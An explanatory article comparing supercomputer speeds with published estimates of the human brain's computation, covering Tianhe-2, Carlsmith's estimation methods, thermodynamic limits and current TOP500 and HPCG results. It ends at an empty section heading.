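# Supercomputers and the human brain: why computing speed is not enough for practical use

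## What does it mean to say a computer is faster than a brain?

A supercomputer is a computer with thousands of processors that work on the same problem at once. Engineers rank these machines by how many arithmetic operations they perform each second, and researchers have tried to estimate how many a computer would need to perform each second to do what a human brain does. The fastest supercomputers now exceed most of those estimates. They also fill halls, cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and draw tens of megawatts, while a brain runs on about 20 watts.

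In January 2015, the blog post *The AI Revolution* brought the comparison to a wide public (Urban, 2015). Urban asked whether the hardware for a machine as intelligent as a person already existed. For the brain, he used an estimate of about 10^16 (ten quadrillion) calculations per second, which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had reached by scaling up professional estimates for single brain regions. Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that was then the fastest in the world, could perform about 34 × 10^15, more than three times as many. But it also took up 720 square metres, drew 24 megawatts and cost $390 million. In the copy of the post that the technology site Gizmodo published with permission, Urban describes Tianhe-2 as "not especially applicable to wide usage", or yet to most commercial or industrial work. The raw power existed, but not in a practical form, though Urban expected affordable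 hardware of that speed within ten years.

### How well the Tianhe-2 figures hold up

The speed is the most certain of the four numbers. TOP500's *November 2014* (2014), the edition of the twice-yearly supercomputer ranking that was current when the post appeared, lists Tianhe-2 at 33.86 × 10^15 operations per second. It also gives the machine's power as 17.8 megawatts, well below 24. Both power figures are sound, but the lower one is the IT power, which covers only the computing equipment, while the higher one includes cooling. The higher figure divided by the lower is about 1.35, a ratio engineers call power usage effectiveness (PUE).

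The figure of 720 square metres for Tianhe-2's floor area is from its earlier site in Changsha, home of the defence university that built it. Pu (2013), in *China bytes back with fastest computer*, reported that area and 170 cabinets in June 2013. The whole machine had moved to Guangzhou by the end of that October, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *Tianhe-2 located in SYSU remains the world's fastest supercomputer*.

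The price is much less certain. Tsay (2013), in *The Tianhe-2 Supercomputer*, gave a "purported" cost of 2.4 billion yuan, or about $390 million. Tan and Liu (2012), in *Guangzhou to Spend 2.4 Billion RMB on the World's Fastest Computer*, heard that figure from the city's mayor in March 2012, just before he left to place the order. Pu gave $407.5 million for a project that included Tianhe-2, and Xinhua's *China Builds World's Fastest Supercomputer* (2013) put the machine at $100 million. Perhaps the larger sums cover the computing centre as well as the computer, although the mayor spoke of the computer's own price. Few buyers could have afforded one at any of these prices.

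Tianhe-2 was also expensive to run. CCAS's *CHINA-S&T*, a note from an Indian research centre, put the electricity bill in 2014 at 400,000 to 600,000 yuan a day. That is believable, since running at 24 megawatts for a day uses 576,000 kilowatt-hours, which makes the price roughly one yuan per kilowatt-hour. Researchers complained about this cost and about a shortage of software. Programmers have to tailor a program to a supercomputer before it can use all the processors at once, and Tsay warned that without such programs the machines can stand idle for long periods. A professor of automobile engineering at Tsinghua University likened designing cars on Tianhe-2 to chasing a chicken with an axe.

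Other users had work that suited the machine. The head of computing at the genome institute BGI told Pu that a scan for genetic variation across more than 500 people would take a single computer over four years and Tianhe-2 ten minutes. So even in 2013, whether the machine was practical depended partly on the job. It was far more powerful than a carmaker needed but about right for a genome institute, provided the institute could use it for ten minutes without having to own it.

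### What the machine's speed counts

Computers store most scientific data as floating-point numbers, whose decimal point can shift, so the same format can hold the width of an atom and the distance to a star. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two such numbers. The total number of FLOP measures the amount of work, as kilometres measure the length of a journey, while FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures speed.

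A petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, an exaflop/s is 10^18, and a zettaflop/s is 10^21. Tianhe-2 ran at about 34 petaflop/s. LineShine, the Chinese machine that tops the latest list from TOP500 (2026), runs at 2.198 exaflop/s, about 65 times as fast as Tianhe-2 and about 220 times Kurzweil's figure for the brain.

These are speeds for 64-bit numbers. The precision of a number is how many bits, or binary digits, the computer uses to store it. With 64 bits it keeps about sixteen significant decimal digits, which matters in a long simulation where small rounding errors accumulate. With 8 bits it can distinguish only 256 values. Today's AI models work well with such low precision, and 8-bit operations take much less circuitry and energy, so chip makers quote far higher speeds for them. An Nvidia H100, a chip commonly used as a unit of AI computing capacity, has a peak of about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations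 per second. On the standard test for supercomputers, which uses 64-bit arithmetic, it reaches roughly 4 × 10^13, a fiftieth as many. Half a million H100s therefore amount to a zettaflop/s at 8 bits but only about a fiftieth of that at 64. Kurzweil's "calculations per second", as Urban used them, have no specified precision, and this alone makes the factor of three between Tianhe-2 and the brain a rough one.

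A machine also has two speeds at any given precision. The peak speed is calculated on paper, and Netlib's *Theoretical Peak Performance* defines it as the fastest a machine can run "without software or data". TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of an old Intel processor that ticks 1.5 billion times a second and completes four operations per tick, for a peak of 6 billion FLOP/s. Multiplying by the number of processors gives the peak of the whole machine. No program exceeds this peak, and hardly any reach it, because processors spend time waiting for data.

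To measure sustained speed for the ranking, operators time a run of LINPACK, a program that solves a large set of simultaneous equations. The standard method takes about (2/3)n³ operations for n equations in n unknowns, and the operators divide that count by the run time. Ten million equations, for example, need about 6.7 × 10^20 operations, which Tianhe-2 would finish in about five and a half hours at its listed speed. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* explains that the rules forbid both lower precision and methods that need fewer multiplications. Such a method would shorten the run, and the machine would be credited with operations it never performed.

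Tianhe-2 sustained 33.86 petaflop/s, about 62 percent of its 54.9 petaflop/s peak. LineShine sustains about 80 percent of its peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The share of peak that a workload uses is called its utilisation, and it is lower on most real programs than on LINPACK, which is a very regular problem. Writers often confuse sustained and peak speed. Tsay at one point calls the 33.86 petaflop/s Tianhe-2's "peak performance", while Xinhua uses "peak" for the 54.9. Urban used the sustained figure, which was more cautious.

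A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is one joule per second. At 20 watts, a brain uses about half a kilowatt-hour a day, while Tianhe-2 uses 576,000 kilowatt-hours. The usual measure of efficiency is operations per joule, which is a machine's speed divided by its power. Tianhe-2 performs about 1.4 billion operations per joule at its sustained 64-bit speed, with cooling included. A brain that performs Kurzweil's 10^16 operations per second would manage 5 × 10^14 per joule, about 350,000 times as many. This ratio is proportional to the brain estimate, so if 10^15 operations per second would be enough, it falls to about 35,000.

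### What a brain's speed could mean

A human brain holds about 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells. This count is later and more precise than the 100 billion Urban gave. Each neuron receives signals from many others. When enough signals arrive together, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along its length. The spike reaches other neurons through synapses, the junctions between cells, and makes those neurons more or less likely to fire.

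Nothing in this process is a floating-point operation. Computers have long been faster than people at arithmetic. A cheap one multiplies two ten-digit numbers in a split second, while most people need pencil and paper. A computer's individual parts are also much faster than the brain's. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, by Urban's figures, while an ordinary processor in 2015 ran at 2 billion cycles a second, which is ten million times as fast. The brain makes up for its slow parts by having billions of them active at once.

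An estimate of the brain's speed is the number of FLOP/s a computer would need to do what all those spikes and synapses do together. It depends on how much of the biology the estimator thinks a computer has to reproduce. Saying that Tianhe-2 was faster than a brain means that its speed exceeded one such estimate, Kurzweil's.

Much of what a brain does is pass messages, so its speed can also be measured that way. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats the brain as a network and measures its speed by how many connections carry a signal each second. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, where an edge is a link between two points of a network. The Graph500 list ranks computers by the same kind of measure. Tianhe-2, which led the world in LINPACK, came sixth on a Graph500 list from its time in Changsha, with about 2,061 billion edges per second. It ran that test on only 196,608 of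 its 3.12 million processor cores, so the result probably understates its speed. Even so, a machine can rank higher in arithmetic than in passing messages, and a single figure in FLOP/s doesn't show this difference.

### Would equal speed bring equal ability?

Urban claimed that a machine must equal the brain's raw computing capacity to be as intelligent as the brain. He wrote explicitly in the post that raw power does not make a computer intelligent, though the comparison can give that impression, and he admitted that nobody yet knew how to supply the rest.

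Luke Muehlhauser was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015), he argued that computers need not pass the brain in computing power before anyone knows how to build a machine of general human ability, though he thought they probably would. He pointed out that engineers did not design planes much like birds, and that an AI need not share the brain's design. A sufficiently efficient design might outdo people in every relevant field with much less computing power than a brain has, especially since evolution is, in his words, "a very dumb designer". Urban also compares planes and birds later in his post to argue that copying the brain may be the wrong way to build an AI, but he does not apply the comparison to computing power.

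The reply seems logically sound. A brain estimate describes one way of producing intelligence, and one example cannot show how much computing power every other way needs. But the reply doesn't estimate how much another design would need, and that design could be less efficient than the brain's. Muehlhauser allows for this, since builders with more computing power can use a less efficient design. A crude AI might need many times the brain's speed.

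A figure in FLOP/s also leaves out the computation needed to produce the design in the first place. Developers of current AI systems first train a model, using a single very large computation that adjusts it until it performs well. They then run the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference. Estimates of the brain's speed cover only the running. If learning took as many operations as a brain performs in its first thirty years, it would take about 10^25 FLOP at Kurzweil's rate. Tianhe-2, though more than three times as fast as his estimate for the brain, would have needed almost nine years to perform them.

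## How much computation does a brain perform?

AI Impacts' survey *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates for the brain ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, though AI Impacts has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015. Tianhe-2's sustained 64-bit speed was about 34,000 times the lowest estimate, while the highest estimate was about 300 billion times Tianhe-2's speed.

Much of the spread in the estimates arises because researchers were answering different questions. Some asked how fast a computer must be to do what a brain does, such as recognise a face or plan a journey, by any method. Others asked how fast it must be to simulate the brain's cells closely enough that the simulated cells behave like real ones. Simulation usually takes far more computation. A pocket calculator multiplies two numbers in a few steps, but a program that tracks the voltage in each of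 the calculator's transistors needs a huge number of operations to get the same answer.

Joseph Carlsmith wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI might equal people. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, stresses that he is not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

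"Enough" is a weaker claim than "equivalent". Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by studying an old steel one. If 100,000 bricks can do the work of the steel, then that many are enough, though a cleverer design might need fewer. Asking how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to makes little sense, and for the same reason he does not offer 10^15 as the brain's true speed.

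He used four methods. The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose work computers can already do and scales up to the whole brain. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the signals between cells. The limit method uses the brain's power supply to calculate an upper limit on its computation, and the communication method compares communication within the brain to communication within a computer.

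### Scaling up from one part of the brain

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which sends its output to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. He assumed that the retina's job is to detect edges and motion. From his work on robot vision, he estimated that each detection takes about 100 calculations, and he allowed each fibre ten detections a second, roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate images. A million fibres times ten detections a second times 100 calculations gives 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. Moravec rounded this ratio to 100,000 and so estimated 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

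Both steps are open to question. The retina also anticipates moving objects, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements, so 10^9 leaves out some of its computation. Scaling by the number of neurons instead of weight lowers the total to between 10^12 and 10^13, while scaling by synapses raises it to as much as 10^15. Moravec defended using weight and volume because neurons in the retina are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who has written on brain emulation, preferred to count neurons.

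Newer models of the retina lead to much higher figures. Two research groups trained neural networks, which are AI models built from layers of simple arithmetic units, to predict the spikes an animal's retina sends out in response to natural images. Carlsmith estimates that these networks need 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP/s for each output cell. That implies 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a human retina and, depending on how the figure is scaled up, 10^16 to 10^20 for a brain. He considers this only weak evidence for a high figure, because nobody has shown that networks of that size are necessary. He also finds it surprising that the functions Moravec left out would increase the computation by a factor of 10,000 or more. Part of the gap may come from a difference in task, since a program can find the edges in an image without reproducing the exact spikes a retina produces.

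In 2005, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from parts of it. One program for locating sounds needed about 10^11 calculations per second. He assumed it did the work of a thousandth of the brain, which gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, used about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would need 10^15 calculations per second.

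The 10^16 that Urban quoted is higher than either, and it matches a different calculation of Kurzweil's. Kurzweil multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each, and then by 200 operations per second for each connection, because he thought a connection needs five milliseconds to reset. The product is 2 × 10^16, which he rounded to 10^16. This figure assumes that every synapse is always operating at its maximum rate.

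Carlsmith tried the same approach with vision. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network from 2019, takes about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture with roughly human accuracy, so it needs 10^10 FLOP/s to classify ten pictures a second. In his middle case, he assumed that 1 percent of a person's visual cortex does this task, which is between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of all the brain's neurons. He also assumed that a program fully as good as a person would need 100 times as much computation. These assumptions give 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He admits that he more or less made these percentages up. Every estimate of this kind depends on the share of the brain that does the same job as the program, and nobody can measure that share.

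### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method. Its core is a multiplication:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × FLOP per spike

Synapses are hard to count, partly because they begin to decay soon after death. Most estimates are 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in total.

Carlsmith uses a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but each spike uses energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. He estimated the cortex's actual average at 0.16. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, but researchers tend to record from active cells because they are easiest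 to detect. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

The third input is the number of operations that each spike requires. When a spike crosses a synapse, it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer can represent this with one addition. Studies suggest that each synapse stores only a few bits, so the addition need not be precise, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough. Others include more detail, such as the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who allowed 40 FLOP per spike to capture how the effect of a signal rises and fades over 20 milliseconds, and at least another 10 for learning. Carlsmith uses an upper value of 100 FLOP per spike to leave room for complications he may have missed.

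The smallest values give 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP per spike, or 10^13 FLOP/s. The largest give 10^15 × 1 × 100, or 10^17 FLOP/s. Values in the middle, such as 3 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 10, give about 10^15 FLOP/s.

Within these ranges, the number of FLOP per spike can change the answer a hundredfold, while the number of synapses and the firing rate can each change it tenfold. However, differences between authors' estimates have often come more from the firing rate. Kurzweil assumed 200 spikes per second and got 10^16, but his calculation gives 10^13 to 10^14 with Carlsmith's rates. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed 100 spikes per second and got 10^17 operations per second. He would have got 10^15 with a rate of one.

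The choice of when to count an operation can matter more than any of the three inputs. Carlsmith counts one only when a spike arrives. Many simulators instead update every synapse at every step of a clock, whether or not a spike has arrived. With steps of one millisecond, that means 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second before any allowance for detail. At one spike per second, 999 of every 1,000 updates change nothing. Leaving these out seems fair when estimating how much arithmetic a computer must do, but ordinary chips are poor at skipping them, so a real machine might have to perform many of them anyway.

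### The cost of modelling a neuron

A model must also determine when each neuron fires. A neuron could fire at any moment, so a simple program checks every neuron at every time step. These frequent checks offset the fact that there are thousands of synapses for every neuron. The amount of computation then depends on how detailed the neuron model has to be. The table gives Carlsmith's figures for 10^11 neurons.

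| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, two equations | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, currents through the cell membrane | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |
| Seven-layer neural network that imitates one cortical neuron | about 2 × 10^10 | about 2 × 10^21 |
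| Detailed physical model of the same neuron | perhaps 10^13 | perhaps 10^24 |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a neuron model from the 1950s, already includes more detail than a computer would need to match the brain's abilities. Part of his evidence is that simpler models predict spikes fairly well. One of them matched 96 percent of a more detailed model's spikes to within two milliseconds. Another simple model did less well on real cells, predicting about 82 percent of the spikes of one type of neuron and 60 percent of another's. In many such experiments, researchers inject current straight into the cell body, which bypasses the branches where most signals normally arrive. Nobody knows how accurate the predictions have to be, because the tasks that most neurons perform are unknown.

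Learning requires additional computation because experience changes the strength of synapses. A simple learning rule takes perhaps three to five FLOP per update, and the method developers use to train most AI models roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. Many of the brain's lasting changes are also slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of the tiny spines that carry synapses appear or vanish over two weeks. Carlsmith therefore thinks that 1 to 100 FLOP per spike would cover learning too, but he calls learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that brains may also learn by adjusting ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane. A brain has far more ion channels than synapses, so modelling each one would raise the total.

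### The case for higher figures

The largest dispute concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. Dendrites can combine signals in complicated ways and produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from live animals, they spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. Simple models leave this out and treat dendrites as wires that carry every signal to the cell body.

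In a study published in 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure how complicated a neuron's input-output behavior is. They fed random signals to a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron and trained neural networks to predict its output to the millisecond. They needed a network seven layers deep. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty seems to come from those receptors. Carlsmith calculates that the larger network requires about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Running one for each neuron in a brain would require about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

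Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, had reached a similar total in 2015, about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which included computation in dendrites. He also estimated that the fastest computer of July 2013 managed only 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s on practical work, much less than its score on the standard test. These figures made the brain nearly two million times as fast as the machine, whereas Urban estimated that same year that the machine was three times as fast as the brain.

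Beniaguev and his colleagues say that a much smaller network might do the same job as theirs, so their result gives an upper bound on the neuron's complexity. Their network also predicted the behaviour of another computer model, whose inputs may not resemble those in a living brain. And the size of a predictor is weak evidence of what the thing it predicts can do. Carlsmith points out that a hurricane cannot do a supercomputer's work, even though forecasters need a supercomputer to predict one. The researchers proposed a good test, which is to teach a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure, but Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

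Dario Amodei, another of its advisers, offered a more general argument that dendrites cannot add very much computation. They branch like a tree, and each branch can combine only the signals that arrive on it. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding them takes 1,000 FLOP, and turning the sum into an output might take ten more, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each of which processes its own sum before passing it on, the total rises to only 1,120. Even with a separate branch for every input, the total could grow by a factor of no more than about 11.

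The two models compared in this argument both process every input at every step, whereas Carlsmith's synapse budget counts only the arrival of spikes. The saving from counting only spikes could disappear if a computer had to recalculate the ten-branch neuron every millisecond. It would then need 1.12 million FLOP/s per neuron and about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain, which is the top of Carlsmith's range. Dendrites of this kind could therefore make 10^15 FLOP/s too low an estimate, but the total would still be far below 10^21 FLOP/s.

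Slow chemical signals are another possible reason for a higher figure. Besides the chemicals that cross synapses, neurons release larger molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the space between cells and can change how whole groups of neurons respond. These signals clearly matter to behaviour, but they probably add little computation. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of them, the effects take longer to appear, and one release acts on many cells at once. A computer could represent that with occasional updates to a whole group. But slow processes interact with fast ones, as the neuroscientist Eve Marder told Carlsmith, and if a brain runs enough of them at once, they might still require a lot of computation in total.

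Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to glia, the brain cells that are not neurons. Better counts put the ratio of glia to neurons at about one to one, not the ten to one that researchers long believed. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. It would be surprising if cells that use so little energy did most of the brain's computing.

### The case for lower figures

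These estimates all assume that a computer must represent individual neurons or synapses, which may be more detail than the brain's tasks require. Neurons are unreliable, and a brain often seems to use many of them to represent one quantity. The combined activity of a local network of thousands of neurons can depend on only about ten independent variables. A program that tracked those variables directly could skip most of the arithmetic.

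A correct count of a device's parts can still lead to a badly wrong estimate of its speed. The V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second. Someone who did not know how it worked might assume one operation per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10^19 operations per second. Its actual peak is about 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Brain estimates are not necessarily too high by the same factor, since a synapse is not a transistor. In a related test in 2017, Eric Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s. They found patterns in the data but no useful account of how the chip processes information.

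The cerebellum normally holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet some reports describe the intelligence of the few people born without one as only mildly affected. Carlsmith still does not cut the estimate by 80 percent to exclude the cerebellum, because it makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass and uses less than a tenth of its energy, and skills such as surgery or calligraphy may well depend on it. An 80 percent cut would also be small compared with the other uncertainties.

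Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that less than 10^15 FLOP/s would match the brain's basic capacity. He compared AI programs with the parts of the brain that he thought did the same work. For example, he estimated that a speech-recognition system that needed 10^9 FLOP/s did the work of at least a thousandth of the brain, which implies at most 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His method has the same weakness as the estimates from vision, since he had to guess what fraction of the brain does each task.

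In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his findings, Carlsmith (2020) judges the reasons to think a computer needs less than 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s stronger than the reasons to think it needs more. He adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary, which may account for part of his verdict. He also acknowledges that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures.

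### The ceiling set by heat

Physics provides a check that depends less on how neurons work. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. A bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it leaves one known state where there were two possible ones. This makes the computer more orderly, so by the second law of thermodynamics its surroundings must become more disordered by at least as much. The minimum heat released per bit is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules.

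Erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. An ordinary 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least eight bits. The brain could therefore perform at most about 9 × 10^20 such operations per second. Multiplier circuits of the kind in today's chips erase about 512 bits for an 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the limit to about 10^19.

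Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive, because the limit applies only to erasing bits. In theory, a computer can perform any calculation with hardly any erasure if it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. For instance, it could make a multiplication reversible by saving one of the two inputs. A brain that worked this way could exceed the ceiling.

He thinks it very unlikely that brains do, mainly because they waste so much energy. A typical spike in the cortex carries roughly one bit of information but releases at least ten billion times as much heat as erasing one bit requires. Reversible computers would need parts that lose almost no energy, and neurons look nothing like that. Several of the physicists he asked were confident that the brain computes far less than the ceiling allows, though Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought some nearly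 reversible processes in the brain were possible.

This limit on bit erasures is too high to help decide between estimates of 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, it could erase seven million bits for each one and still stay within the limit. The limit does cast doubt on the estimate of 2 × 10^21. If each operation erased eight bits, that much ordinary arithmetic would need more than twice the brain's entire power supply, even on perfect hardware. The seven-layer network therefore probably performs a lot of arithmetic that has no counterpart in the neuron it imitates.

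### Simulating the cells

In their 2008 report *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to copy a particular brain into software at many levels of detail. AI Impacts gives their figures for the three levels that participants in a workshop on the subject found most plausible. A network of spiking neurons would take 10^18 FLOP/s. A model of the electrical activity within each cell would take 10^22 FLOP/s, and one that also followed the cell's chemistry would take 10^25 FLOP/s.

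These figures are rough and are based on updating every part at every time step. Carlsmith notes that the 10^18 does not seem to follow from Sandberg and Bostrom's own method, which assumes 10^15 parts, ten FLOP for each and 1,000 steps a second, giving 10^19. People who attend a workshop on brain emulation are also not a neutral sample. Across all the levels of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom considered, the estimates run from 10^15 for a model of whole groups of neurons to 10^43 for one that follows single molecules.

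The two higher figures for the plausible levels exceed the heat ceiling for 8-bit operations by factors of about 11 and 11,000, so no brain could perform that much ordinary arithmetic on 20 watts. The figures can exceed the ceiling because they count the operations needed to simulate a brain's physics, which the brain itself does not have to calculate. Simulating a glass of water molecule by molecule would also take an enormous amount of computation.

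Whether a supercomputer is faster than a brain therefore depends on which kind of estimate one uses. LineShine, which sustains 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, is about 2,200 times as fast as Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for the brain's tasks. It has about twice the speed that Sandberg and Bostrom estimate is needed to simulate the brain as a network of spiking neurons, but only about 1/4,500 of the speed they estimate is needed to simulate the electrical activity within cells.

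### Memory and communication

A computer also needs memory for the synapse strengths. One study found that a synapse can store at least 4.7 bits, though other estimates go as low as a quarter of a bit. At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses hold about 60 to 600 terabytes. A program that used one 8-bit number per synapse would need 100 to 1,000 terabytes.

An H100's peak 8-bit speed is twice Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second, but its memory holds only 80 gigabytes. Storing one byte for every synapse would take between 1,250 and 12,500 H100s. A program that worked synapse by synapse would therefore be limited by memory long before speed, though one that performed the brain's tasks in some other way might not need to store so many numbers.

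A computer that matched the brain would also have to move signals between its parts. AI Impacts estimates this traffic for the brain in TEPS, the number of connections used per second. Like Carlsmith's calculation, its estimate starts by multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, which gives 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. The American supercomputer Sequoia, which led the Graph500 list in November 2014, managed about 24 trillion, near the bottom of that range. The comparison assumes that a spike carries about as much information as one step in the computer test. The networks also differ in that each neuron has several thousand connections, while each point in the test network has only about 32.

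AI Impacts then converted the estimate into FLOP/s. In eight supercomputers it found 1 to 2 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, and at that ratio the brain would perform between about 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The top of Carlsmith's range, about 10^17 FLOP/s, falls between these figures. They are high mostly because of the conversion, so they give little independent support for a high estimate. The ratio amounts to 500 or 600 FLOP for every signal, while Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. Supercomputers are designed for work that needs that much arithmetic, and nothing suggests that a brain has the same ratio of arithmetic to communication. Christiano made a similar comparison with a single V100 chip and found the brain's communication no better than the chip's, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

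## How fast are the largest machines, and how much of that speed is usable?

Five machines now sustain at least 10^18 64-bit operations per second on LINPACK. The latest TOP500 list, published on 16 November 2026, has the same ten machines at the top as the June list and only 27 new machines overall, the fewest ever. The figures below are from the June table in TOP500 (2026), in units of 10^18 FLOP/s.

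| Machine | Country | Sustained speed | Peak speed | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.198 | 2.736 | 80% |
| El Capitan | United States | 1.809 | 2.821 | 64% |
| Frontier | United States | 1.353 | 2.056 | 66% |
| Aurora | United States | 1.012 | 1.980 | 51% |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.000 | 1.226 | 82% |

El Capitan has a higher peak speed than LineShine, but LineShine leads because it uses a larger share of its peak. Aurora's peak is about 60 percent higher than JUPITER's, yet the two machines sustain almost the same speed. The shares are approximate because TOP500 calculates peak speed from the advertised clock rate, which some processors can temporarily exceed.

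The 500 machines on the TOP500 list together sustain 19.57 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). LineShine alone provides 11 percent of that total. The fiftieth-fastest machine now reaches 55.81 petaflop/s and the hundredth 22.74, so a machine as fast as Tianhe-2, the world's fastest when Urban wrote, would rank between them.

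### Why LINPACK flatters a machine

LINPACK solves a dense set of equations, in which every unknown appears in every equation. This suits computers well because it takes a lot of arithmetic for each number they fetch from memory. Solving n equations takes about (2/3)n³ operations on n² coefficients, or about (2/3)n operations per coefficient. With ten million equations, that is nearly seven million operations per coefficient. A processor can work on one block of numbers for a long time while the next block arrives, so its arithmetic units rarely wait.

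TOP500 also lets operators choose the size of the problem and tune the software to get the best result from their machine. A larger problem means more arithmetic for each number stored, so operators usually fill most of the memory. TOP500 warns that the result does not reflect a system's overall performance, "as no single number ever can".

Many scientific programs do much less arithmetic on each number. A weather model, for instance, divides the atmosphere into cells, and each cell directly affects only its neighbours, so nearly all the coefficients in the resulting equations are zero. Such equations are called sparse. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark, or HPCG, times a machine on a sparse problem. The program starts with a guess and improves it in repeated passes. The main calculation in each pass reads every nonzero coefficient and uses it for one multiplication and one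 addition. A 64-bit coefficient takes up eight bytes, so the machine has to move at least eight bytes for every two operations, and its speed depends mostly on how fast the memory can deliver numbers. Data Center Knowledge's *Looking Beyond Linpack* (2013) reported that HPCG, then new, would supplement rather than replace LINPACK in assessing the machines on the list.

LineShine also ranks first on this test, but with only 22.0 petaflop/s, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). That is 0.8 percent of its peak, and less than Tianhe-2 scored on LINPACK in 2013. El Capitan reaches 0.6 percent of its peak and Aurora 0.3 percent. Fugaku, a Japanese machine that ranks ninth on LINPACK, is third on HPCG with 16.0 petaflop/s, or 3 percent of its peak. Its peak is only a fifth of LineShine's, but its processors have very fast memory relative to their arithmetic speed.

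Most programs run at speeds between the two test results. A program that modelled a brain synapse by synapse would probably be closer to HPCG, because the brain's wiring is also sparse and each signal needs few operations. LineShine's HPCG speed is 22 times Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, but only about twice Kurzweil's 10^16. It is about 1/45 of Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons, an estimate that LineShine exceeds on LINPACK.

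HPCG may be too harsh a test for this purpose because it uses 64-bit numbers. A program that stored each synapse in 8 bits would move an eighth as much data and might run up to eight times as fast, but LineShine would still be well short of 10^18.

### What lower precision adds

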